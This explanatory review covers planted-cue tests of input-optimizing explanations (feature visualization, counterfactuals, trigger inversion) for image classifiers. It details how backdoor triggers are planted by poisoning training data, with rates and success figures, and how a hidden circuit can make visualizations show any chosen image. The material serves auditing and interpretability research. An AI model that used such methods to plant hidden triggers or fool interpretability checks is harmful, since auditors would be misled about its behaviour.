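# Planted-cue tests of explanations that optimize a network's input

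## What are input-optimizing explanations, and why test them with planted cues?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a numerical score for each class in its training data. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. To train the network, its builders feed it labelled images and adjust its weights until the scores fit the labels. The labels specify the right class for each image but not which features should determine it, so a network can become accurate by using features its builders would not have chosen.

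Some explanation methods, called input-optimizing explainers, are meant to expose those features by search. Software alters or generates inputs until the network responds strongly, and a person then inspects the result. To test these methods, researchers train a network on a cue they inserted themselves and check whether the explainer reveals it.

### A hospital tag that predicts pneumonia

A network trained on chest X-rays can come to depend on the wrong thing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. The disease appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled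 data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

Zech and colleagues then set the pneumonia rates themselves. When the rates were equal at the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

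A separate network, trained only to name the hospital, did so correctly on 99.95% of NIH images, and heat maps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a later paper for the claim that pneumonia networks rely on the metal tokens instead of on signs of disease. The 2018 evidence does not establish this, because the heat maps came from the hospital-naming network, not from the pneumonia network. Also, in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia diagnoses depended on something that differs between hospitals, which may or may not have been the token.

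The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any feature that people have not chosen as relevant to the task. A shortcut arises when the network bases its decisions on that correlation. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it minimizes average error over the training images. If the spurious feature is easier to learn than the relevant ones, or less noisy, the network tends to rely on it.

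A network relies on a feature to the degree that adding, removing or changing the feature changes the network's output. Reliance is therefore different from a correlation in the data, and only an intervention can measure it.

### Searching for an input

The heat maps in the X-ray study are attribution maps, which mark the regions of an existing image that contributed to a score. They therefore cannot show a feature that the image lacks. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) consider this a serious limit when searching for unknown faults, because a user who already has images containing the troublesome feature could simply check how the network classifies them. Even when they gave 16 attribution tools images that clearly showed the feature, most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking it.

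Input-optimizing explainers construct the input instead. Their common form is

x* = argmax over x′ of [ s(x′) − λR(x′) ]

where s(x′) is some response of the network to the input x′, R(x′) is a penalty on inputs that the user considers implausible, and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) describes the procedure as training with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Typically the search begins from random noise. The program computes how the objective would respond to a small change in each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

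Without the penalty R, the search usually produces an image that means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the source of a widely used recipe, reports that plain optimization yields images full of high-frequency noise that the network responds to strongly. *SALVE* (2025) uses a typical penalty, which applies to large pixel values and to total variation, the amount of difference between neighbouring pixels. It also applies random transformations to the image at each step, so that only patterns that survive them can build up.

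A stronger remedy is a generator G, a model trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers, the latent code z. The search adjusts z instead of the pixels, with x′ = G(z), so every candidate is an image that G can produce. The explainer's prior is everything in the method, apart from the network being explained, that favours some images over others. It includes the penalty, the way the program represents the image, and the generator if there is one.

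Most of the explainers that researchers have tested with planted cues fall into four families, and each is a special case of this search.

In feature visualization, the simplest version, s is the activation of a neuron or a whole layer, or the score of a class, and the search uses no real photograph. *Feature Visualization* found that maximizing a class's raw score gives better images than maximizing its probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

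Generator-guided synthesis uses an image generator to search for inputs. One technique that Casper and colleagues tested alters the generator's latent code until the generated patch, when pasted into photographs, pushes the classifier towards a chosen class. Another variant uses diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, nudge the image at every denoising step in the direction that raises s.

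A counterfactual image is a real photograph x changed just enough to flip the classifier's prediction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) states the classical problem as minimizing the distance d(x, x̃) between the original and the edited image x̃, subject to two conditions: the classifier's output must change sign, and x̃ must stay among plausible images. If the first condition is made a term of the objective, the problem has the general form again, with distance from x in place of R. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) searches for the edit in latent space. Its method encodes the photograph as z and looks for a small shift ε such that the decoded image G(z + ε) receives the desired prediction. It penalizes both changed pixels and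 large or scattered shifts in z.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example of what a user hopes to learn from these explanations. A classifier separates smiling from unsmiling faces. One counterfactual gives the person a smile. Another leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark on the photograph more opaque, which suggests that the classifier may have learned to use the watermark.

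Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern rather than a whole image. The pattern might be a patch that makes the network output a chosen class whatever photograph it is placed on. The response s is the score of that class across many photographs carrying the same patch, and R keeps the patch small. TABOR, a trigger-inversion method that Casper and colleagues tested, penalizes both the size and the norm of the pattern. For a language model, the pattern would be a phrase. Trigger inversion has a narrower purpose than the other families because the user suspects that somebody has hidden a trigger in the network and wants to reconstruct it.

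### Two sources for every picture

Each of these searches answers to the network through s and to the explainer's designer through R or G. Zhou and colleagues make the point exact. Maximizing s(x′) − λR(x′) amounts to finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to

exp(s(x′)) × exp(−λR(x′)).

The second factor does not involve the network. It acts as a prior in statistics does, stating which images are likely before any evidence comes in. The finished picture mixes the two factors, and nobody can tell by eye how much each contributed. A penalty on total variation, for instance, yields smooth pictures whether or not smoothness affects the network's output. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularization a further "pre-interpretation", necessary before the images make intuitive sense.

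Generators make the problem worse because their output is so convincing. *Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest how much the choice of method can affect an explanation. They took 100 internal features of the vision network DINOv3 and visualized each with three methods: direct optimization of an image, optimization of a text prompt for an image generator, and their own steered diffusion model. They tuned the methods to comparable activation levels, with means of 16.51, 15.34 and 16.20. The pictures differed even though the network was the same, so the differences must come mostly from the methods. Pictures made through text prompts often showed other subjects altogether. When the group replaced a diffusion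 model trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet with one trained on 70,000 faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479 and another barely changed. They advise reading every explanation relative to its prior.

In Zhou and colleagues' human study, four people rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept. The steered diffusion model averaged 2.92, and the other two methods averaged 1.92 and 1.95. These ratings are good evidence of clarity, but the features had no ground-truth labels, so the raters' answers could not be checked. A prior that turns everything into a crisp photograph would also do well on this scale. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. Bender and colleagues would rather have a poor-looking counterfactual that correctly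 reveals the features the network uses than a beautiful one that does not.

A weaker prior would not solve the problem, because the response s can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added to a standard classifier a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or an optimized one and routes the two differently. They could then make feature visualizations of the altered network show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

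Geirhos and colleagues had deliberately altered that network, and few networks contain such a circuit. However, they also examined an unaltered network, comparing its activations for visualizations of a class with its activations for photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, these differed about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. An image can therefore truly maximize a network's response and still reveal little about how the network handles the images it normally receives. The researchers recommend visualizations for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about it.

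### What planting adds

Suppose an explainer, run on the pneumonia network, produces an image with a bright token in its corner. The network may rely on the token, or the generator may have added it because it learned from X-rays in which tokens are common. If the image has no token, either the network ignores the token or the search missed it. The image alone is not enough to tell which is true in either case, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

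Planting a cue gives the experimenter a known answer against which to check an explanation. The experimenter chooses a feature, ties it to a label during training, confirms by intervention that the finished network relies on it, and then runs the explainer. The explainer recovers the cue if its output shows the cue well enough for a person, or a stated metric, to identify it. The largest gain is that failures become easier to interpret. An unremarkable picture from an ordinary network could mean that there is no problem to find, but if the network is known to rely on a planted cue, the explainer has missed it. Casper and colleagues compare the test to searching for unknown bugs, except that the truth is known. They add that success should count as one piece of evidence about a tool, not as a sufficient measure of its worth.

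Planted cues come in two kinds. One kind, the spurious cue, is common in the training data and improves accuracy there. For example, in a standard set of bird photographs, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. A network that relies on the background will do well on most of these photographs but misclassify a landbird at the seaside. An experimenter can plant a spurious cue by choosing or editing the training images so that the cue accompanies one label.

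A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour in which a particular feature, the trigger, makes the network give a chosen wrong output. Planting one requires altering very few training images. Casper and colleagues pasted a patch into 1 of every 3,000 images and changed the label to match. The network then answered "bullfrog" for 95.8% of the photographs it had not trained on that had a smiley emoji inserted. For triggers that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, they relabelled about 1 image in 1,500, but the effect was weaker. A fork led to the answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

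*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats this sort of data poisoning as another source of spurious correlation, which is formally correct. But the difference in frequency matters for testing. A spurious cue raises the score on held-out images from the same source, and the damage appears when images come from elsewhere, as they did from Indiana. Any number of ordinary tests can miss a trojan, because their images do not contain the trigger.

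With both kinds, the search can succeed without using the planted cue. A search for a higher "smiling" score can widen the smile and leave the planted cue unchanged; Rodríguez and colleagues call such counterfactuals trivial. Similarly, a search for "bullfrog" may draw a bullfrog, because the objective has no term that favors the planted cue over legitimate features.

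## How is a cue planted, and how is reliance on it confirmed?

An experimenter can count a missed cue as an explainer's failure only after showing that the network uses the cue. Most planted-cue tests broadly follow the procedure in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022).

Researchers choose a cue, such as a hospital tag, and a class for it to accompany. A contamination function takes a training image, its label and the cue, and returns an altered image. In one experiment, it pastes the tag "MGH" onto hand X-rays from the pre-puberty class and leaves all other X-rays unchanged. The researchers then train a network on the altered set in the ordinary way, with no term for the tag in the training objective. To check whether the network relies on the tag, they add it to new images that lack it and count how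 many predictions change. For comparison, they run the same test on a reference model trained the same way but without the planted cue. Its predictions should hardly change.

### Contaminating the training images

The contamination function in that procedure changes the image but not the label. Besides the tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted two vertical stripes and a background blur. Each changes a known region of the image, so the experimenters know where a correct explanation should point. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used a similar overlay on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They printed the class number in the bottom right corner of the photograph, giving each class its own cue.

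Researchers usually plant a trojan by changing both an image and its label. Casper and colleagues pasted patches, such as a smiley emoji, into photographs. Each patch was 64 pixels square in an image 224 pixels square, about a twelfth of its area. They put each patch in a random place, varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges. The blurring matters because the sharp edges of a pasted square are an easy cue to plant by accident, and the network could have learned to predict "bullfrog" from them rather than from the emoji.

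A trigger can be a texture that covers the whole image. For their style trojans, Casper and colleagues used style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the textures of another image. After training, the network classified any photograph with the texture of elephant skin as "ice cream".

Relabeling training images can also plant a trojan, without changing any pixels. Casper and colleagues used an existing object detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, then changed some of their labels to "cicada". They consider such trojans perhaps the most realistic of those they planted, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. Of their twelve ImageNet trojans, the four with natural objects as triggers succeeded on 31% to 43% of test images, while the eight with patches or styles succeeded on 82% to 100%.

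Resampling plants a cue by changing which images enter the training set, while leaving the images and their labels unchanged. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) rendered 100,000 pictures covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then drew training sets in which the colour matched the shape with a chosen probability. If red is the colour matched to triangles, every triangle is red at a probability of 1 and half are red at 0.5. At 0.1, colour and shape are unrelated. An experimenter can also resample photographs of faces, planting a gender bias in a smile classifier by choosing mostly smiling women and unsmiling men. A resampled cue has no pasted edges that could reveal it, but it is harder to intervene on. Adding a tag takes one line of code, whereas changing only a person's apparent gender requires a generator, which may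 change other things too.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance with what they call the spurious score. For a network f, a cue c and the class j that the cue accompanied in training, it is

SC(c, j) = P[ f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

where f(x) is the class the network predicts and x is an image without the cue. In words: among the images that the network does not already assign to the cue's class, the score is the share that move to that class once the cue is added.

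In an example with invented numbers, a network sorts 1,000 untagged hand X-rays into five age classes and assigns 200 of them to pre-puberty. The experimenter sets those 200 aside and adds the tag to the other 800. The network now assigns 712 of the 800 to pre-puberty, so its score is 712/800 = 0.89. A reference model assigns 190 of the untagged images to pre-puberty. Adding the tag to the other 810 moves only 24 of them to that class, so its score is 24/810 ≈ 0.03.

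Setting aside the images that are already in the class makes a real difference. If the experimenter had simply counted all tagged images that the reference model calls pre-puberty, the result would have been (190 + 24)/1,000, or 0.21, and the model would have seemed to rely somewhat on a tag that it almost ignores. (This assumes that the tag moves none of the 190 out of the class.)

Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the planted cues, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The first network in the example is therefore spurious and the second is normal. These cut-offs are conventions. The wide gap between them separates the two groups clearly, but it excludes networks that rely moderately on a cue. Such networks may well be common outside the laboratory.

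Security researchers who study trojans use a similar score, the attack success rate. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of methods for planting and removing trojans, defines it as the share of images carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. The definition does not explicitly exclude images that were already in the target class. Including them could affect the score when there are only five classes, but would hardly matter when there are 1,000.

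Casper and colleagues also report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger, and experimenters use it to check whether planting has damaged the network in general. It fell by 2.9 percentage points when they planted their trojans. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that still receive their original label. The success rate and robust accuracy can add up to less than 1, because a trigger may change the label to something other than the target class. A large patch can do this by covering the object.

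All of these measures depend only on which class the network ranks highest. If adding a tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 0.10 to 0.40 while another class stays ahead at 0.55, the image adds nothing to the spurious score, even though the tag affected the output. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) also uses the name "spurious score", but for a more sensitive measure, the share of test images on which the cue raises the probability of its class by more than a set amount. On this measure, one to three contaminated images were enough for networks to learn a cue from training sets of 50,000 or more. A network could score high on this measure and close to zero on that of Adebayo and colleagues, so numbers from the two cannot be compared.

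Because the experimenter adds the cue with the same function that planted it, the score confirms that the network responds to something the function does, but not that it responds to the part a person would name. A network that reacts to any bright rectangle would score as high for the "MGH" tag as one that reacts to the letters. If an explainer then produces a blank rectangle, the explanation may be right, and the description of the cue it is judged against may be too coarse. Testing the network on tags with other letters, or with none, would show whether it relies on the letters.

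### A perfect correlation may go unused

The intervention is needed even when the cue and its class are perfectly correlated in the data, because the network may still not rely on the cue. If the legitimate features also predict the label, the network can reach full accuracy using the cue, those features, or a mixture of both.

One published benchmark had this problem. In 2020, Adebayo and others paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. They found that a network reached high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. The background was sufficient but not necessary, so the benchmark would have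 penalized an explanation for highlighting the dog, even though the network could use the dog.

Hermann and Lampinen studied what networks represent when two features predict the label equally well. They trained networks on pictures in which, for example, shape and colour always coincided, and tried to read each attribute from the internal activations with a linear classifier. Colour was always much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, which was also the order in untrained networks. The less accessible attribute was sometimes harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. An easy feature sometimes suppressed a more difficult one that predicted the label better.

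This experiment measures what a network represents, which is not quite the same as what it relies on, since activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Still, it gives good reason to expect that a network will rely on an existing colour rather than a planted texture, even when the texture correlates perfectly with the label.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues propose a way to make a network rely on the cue. With two classes, they first flip labels at random, so that each image keeps its original label with probability r. They then add the cue according to the new label. Without using the cue, a network can reach an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so any network that does reliably better must be using it. At r = 0.5, only the cue predicts the new label better than chance.

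A network could beat the limit by luck on a small test set, but the binomial distribution gives the chance of this. With r = 0.8 and 200 test images, a network that ignores the cue has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 95% accuracy.

This guarantee comes from the data and the accuracy alone, without any intervention on the network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5, planting a watermark, a blur, or a change in brightness, hue or noise, and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. The test is less realistic because a network trained on random labels has no legitimate task left, so the explainer does not have to find the cue among real features that the network also uses. Most of the faults that people worry about in practice involve a cue that competes with real features.

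### What a correct explanation looks like under partial reliance

When the network uses both the cue and the original features, an explanation that shows only the cue is wrong too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues work out how the credit should fall, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Let M be the manipulated features (the cue), O the original ones, and a(·) the accuracy the network achieves when only the features in brackets are available. The cue's credit is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features could arrive:

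v(M) = ½ [ a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O) ]

With no features, the network's accuracy is at chance, so a(∅) = 0.5. If the network is nearly perfect and would also be nearly perfect with the cue alone, a(M ∪ O) and a(M) are both about 1. Dividing v(M) by the total credit then gives the cue a share of 1.5 − a(O), which is at least 1.5 − r because the original features alone cannot give an accuracy above r.

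At r = 0.5 the cue should get all the credit. At r = 0.8 any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable, depending on how well the network can use the original features, and at r = 1 the acceptable range widens to 0.5–1. The assumption about a(M) becomes doubtful at r = 1 because the original labels are intact, so the network may not have used the cue at all. The cue's correct share would then be zero, and only an intervention can rule this out.

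Shapley shares suit attribution maps, which distribute credit over an existing image, but counterfactual images need a different standard. If the tag in the invented X-ray example changed the prediction on 400 of the 800 images instead of 712, the score would be 0.5. On those 400, a counterfactual that only adds a tag would be correct. On the other 400, the tag alone wouldn't change the prediction, so a correct counterfactual would have to alter the bones, perhaps along with the tag. A test that expected the tag in every counterfactual would record 400 misses that aren't explainer errors.

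A network can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a data set in which positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom. A network could learn to answer "negative" whenever the top edge is empty. An attribution map for a negative image should then highlight the empty top edge, so the answer key has to count both edges as correct. This problem is harder for explainers that optimize the input, because a picture generated to look as negative as possible might lack a watermark, and a viewer would have to notice that it was missing.

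### Controls

The strength of the cue is the easiest thing to vary. Denain and Steinhardt printed the class number on 100%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the training images. At 100%, the network did much worse on ordinary photographs, which have no number, but at the lower settings this effect nearly disappeared. The network can still rely strongly on the number at those settings, using it when it is present and the object when it isn't. The lower settings are the better test of an explainer because accuracy on ordinary photographs no longer reveals the cue.

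A trojan's strength depends largely on the proportion of training images that carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues tried five proportions from 0.1% to 10%, and without any defence the success rate rose with the proportion in most cases. At 1%, the choice of images to contaminate also mattered. Knowing how a network was trained is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the finished network. Differences in this proportion also make some results hard to compare. Half of the trojaned networks in Denain and Steinhardt's study had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images, roughly a thousand times the rate that Casper and colleagues used for patches.

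When an explainer draws a hospital tag for a network that relies on tags, the tag may still come from the explainer's prior. Reference models help detect this error. If the explainer draws the same tag for a reference model that scores 0.03, the prior is the likely source, and the first result is weak evidence that the explainer detected the network's reliance on tags. The reference model also shows how much of the spurious score is due to the edit itself, for instance because a blur hides features that the network needs.

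Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights differ slightly, and so do their explanations, so a test needs more than one reference network. Denain and Steinhardt trained twelve that differed only in the random seed, which lets them compare the effect of a planted cue with this variation. They note that real networks also differ in architecture and training settings, and that using such a narrow set makes their test easier to pass. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks per condition and averaged the results.

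A further control restricts the cue to images of one source class. In half of their patch and style trojans, Casper and colleagues made the trigger work only in combination with a particular object. For example, a green star turns a wallet into an "orangutan" but is not supposed to affect other objects. For every wallet image they contaminated, they also added the star to an image of something else and kept its correct label, so the network had to learn the combination. The intervention has to check both that the star redirects photographs of wallets, as it did in 98% of cases, and that it has little effect on the network's output for photographs of anything else. An explainer that produces only a green star has recovered the trigger but not the condition under which it works.

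## Do synthesized images help people identify a planted trigger?

Once experimenters have shown that a network uses a trigger, they can show an explainer's images to people who do not know the trigger and ask what the images resemble. Casper and colleagues ran this test on the network behind the bullfrog and cicada examples above. They had trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, for two further passes over ImageNet with the contaminated images mixed in. They picked the output class for each of the twelve trojans at random, so nobody can guess the trigger from the name of the class. For example, the network labels an image containing a donut "spoonbill" and a piggy bank with the texture of jellybeans "ruler".

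### Nine ways to search

Seven of the methods came from earlier work, and two were new. For every trojan, Casper and colleagues generated 100 images with each method and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They gave each method the class that the trojan produces, which a real user might not know. If a trojan worked on only one class of photograph, they also gave photographs of that class to the methods that paste something into photographs.

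TABOR reconstructs a trigger by optimizing a pattern together with a mask that determines where the pattern covers the photograph. Its designers had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had trouble with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results for small triggers, then retuned the method for ImageNet. A style alters the whole photograph, so for the style trojans they spread the mask evenly over the image and relaxed the penalties on size.

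Four of the methods are versions of feature visualization. Two maximize the output neuron of the trojan's class, and two maximize neurons inside the network. To choose the inner neurons, the researchers passed test photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the last layer before the output, one at a time. They visualized the ten neurons whose doubling raised the class score most on average.

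The versions also differ in how they represent the image. A Fourier version builds it from waves and adjusts the strength of each wave. A CPPN version uses a small pattern-producing network to turn each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and the search adjusts that network's weights. In each version, the representation is part of the explainer's prior.

The adversarial-patch method optimizes the pixels of a patch directly, starting from random values. At each step, the program transforms the patch at random, pastes it somewhere in a randomly chosen photograph, and adjusts its pixels to make the target class more likely. The method penalizes the patch's total variation.

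Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are the generator-drawn patches from the first section. The original method, which Casper and colleagues call RFLA-Perturb, alters only the generator's internal activations, not its weights, and produces one patch per run. Their first new method, RFLA-Gen, trains the generator's weights instead, so that the generator produces a range of effective patches and a user can quickly sample and screen many.

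Their second new method, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), returns real photographs. Synthetic images are often hard to describe, and even a recognizable one may influence the network through a hidden pattern rather than the object a person sees in it. SNAFUE therefore uses synthetic patches only to find natural ones.

It begins by making ten synthetic patches with a generator, as in RFLA-Perturb. The program feeds them to the network under study and records the activations in the last layer before the output. It does the same for 265,457 natural images. Some activations vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches and are probably not what makes the patches work, so the program gives activation j the weight

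w_j = max(0, 1 − σ_j/μ_j)

where μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation over the ten patches. An activation that is nearly constant gets a weight close to 1. If its standard deviation exceeds its mean, its weight is 0. A further weighting is meant to favour the synthetic patches that fooled the network most.

The program then ranks the natural images by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their magnitudes. It discards any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely predictions, because a picture of a bullfrog doesn't help explain why the network labels something else a "bullfrog". It takes the 300 most similar images that remain, pastes each into 50 photographs at random positions, and keeps the ten that most raise the probability of the target class.

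SNAFUE can find only images in its collection, and it sometimes misses the trigger even when it is there. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the candidate images, the trigger appeared in the final ten for only two of the four trojans. The filter against the target class is also imperfect. In a search for images that make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned African elephants.

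They also tried SNAFUE on a smaller network without planted trojans. Of 50,000 natural patches for pairs of easily confused classes, 3,451 had a success rate of at least 50%. For pairs that combined clothing with a vehicle, traffic sign or traffic light, only one patch in 1,000 did. Synthetic patches usually worked in both settings. Natural images are thus easier to name than synthetic ones but are often much weaker triggers.

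### What people recognized

The judges were 1,000 paid participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Nobody took part in more than one group, so participants couldn't carry an answer over from another method. For each trojan, participants looked at ten images and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers, and words for natural-object triggers. Casper and colleagues made the questions moderately difficult by choosing wrong options with colours or meanings similar to the trigger's. They also included one question with an obvious answer and discarded the responses of people who failed it.

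A person who guesses at random is right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages by type are calculated from the published result for each trojan.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
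| Class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With images from RFLA-Perturb, the best single method, people identified the right trigger 47% of the time. With all nine methods together, they did so 49% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The images do help, since 47% is nearly four times the rate of guessing and participants had no other information about the network. But a user who relied on any one of these methods would pick the wrong trigger more often than the right one, even when the right one is on the list of choices.

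In his 2024 MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper concludes that synthesis works best when it draws on a model's internal representations, as the RFLA methods and SNAFUE do. The averages only partly support this. CPPN images of the class output, which need neither a generator nor a collection of photographs, came within two points of SNAFUE and were the best single method for patches.

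Only in the CPPN versions did images of inner neurons help people less than images of the class output, at 24% against 37%. With both Fourier versions, people did about as well as guessing. Casper and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the difference: a network probably recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron represents it, and many of the neurons that raise the class score are unrelated to the trigger. The standard software also failed for some inner neurons and produced plain grey images, which may account for part of the gap.

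The results for single trojans are much more uneven than the averages suggest.

| Trigger | Network's answer | Trigger's success rate | Best single method | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | Bullfrog | 95.8% | Class output, CPPN: 97% | 70% |
| Clownfish (patch) | Albatross | 93.3% | RFLA-Perturb: 93% | 73% |
| Green star (patch, on wallets) | Orangutan | 98.0% | Class output, CPPN: 73% | 55% |
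| Strawberry (patch, on red wolves) | Goose | 92.0% | RFLA-Gen: 69% | 35% |
| Jaguar (style) | Vizsla | 98.1% | Class output, Fourier: 35% | 12% |
| Elephant skin (style) | Ice cream | 100% | RFLA-Gen: 43% | 4% |
| Jellybeans (style, on piggy banks) | Ruler | 96.0% | TABOR: 45% | 7% |
| Wood grain (style, on ladles) | Capuchin | 82.0% | RFLA-Perturb: 26% | 7% |
| Fork (natural) | Cicada | 30.8% | RFLA-Perturb: 98% | 88% |
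| Apple (natural) | Bucket | 38.7% | SNAFUE: 97% | 94% |
| Sandwich (natural) | Cellphone | 37.2% | RFLA-Gen: 100% | 96% |
| Donut (natural) | Spoonbill | 42.8% | RFLA-Gen: 86% | 45% |

People recognized natural-object triggers best, even though these changed the network's answer least often. The question format may have contributed, since participants chose among words for natural objects and among pictures for everything else. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because it was the same for every method and only some methods did better on natural objects. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE did much better on natural objects than on patch triggers, while adversarial patches and CPPN images of the class output did much worse. The first three methods favour realistic objects, which suggests that a good match between the trigger and the explainer's prior mattered more than the trigger's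 measured strength.

RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen both use a generator to search for patches that fool the same network, and they differ mainly in which part of the generator the search adjusts, but they could give opposite results. With RFLA-Perturb's images, 98% of participants identified the fork, compared with 1% with RFLA-Gen's. For the strawberry, RFLA-Gen did better, at 69% compared with 10% for RFLA-Perturb.

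A score of 1% for the fork is also far below the 12% or so expected from guessing. Either the images resembled one of the wrong options, or they resembled nothing and most people were drawn to the same wrong options. A user misled this way would be confident in a wrong answer, which is arguably worse than having no answer.

Casper and colleagues recommend using a toolbox of methods rather than searching for a single best one, because each method has a different prior and it is hard to predict which will work on a given trojan. The highest scores for each trojan in the table, which show how much a toolbox could gain, average 72% over all twelve trojans and 89% over the eight that are not styles. Both averages are slightly too high because the best of nine noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. People who saw all the images together scored 49% and 70% on the same two sets. For the donut, they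 scored 45%, compared with 86% for people who saw only the RFLA-Gen images. Adding methods makes it more likely that some image shows the trigger, but viewers then have to pick that image out from many that don't.

No method recovered the styles. Across the nine methods, people chose the right style 14% of the time on average, which is close to guessing. The few higher scores are weak evidence of recovery. TABOR reached 45% on jellybeans, but its images looked essentially like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options.

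Part of the difficulty may be that adversarial patches, both RFLA methods and SNAFUE all produce something to paste into a photograph, and a pasted square can't change the style of the rest of the picture. The network clearly relied on something in the elephant-skin texture, but the methods failed to reveal it.

Human surveys are slow and expensive, so Casper and colleagues also had CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text or another image, answer the same questions. Its average confidence in the correct option was never above 21% for any method, whereas people's scores ranged from 12% to 47%. CLIP's confidence varied by trigger, reaching 95% for the sandwich but no more than 15% for the smiley emoji with any method.

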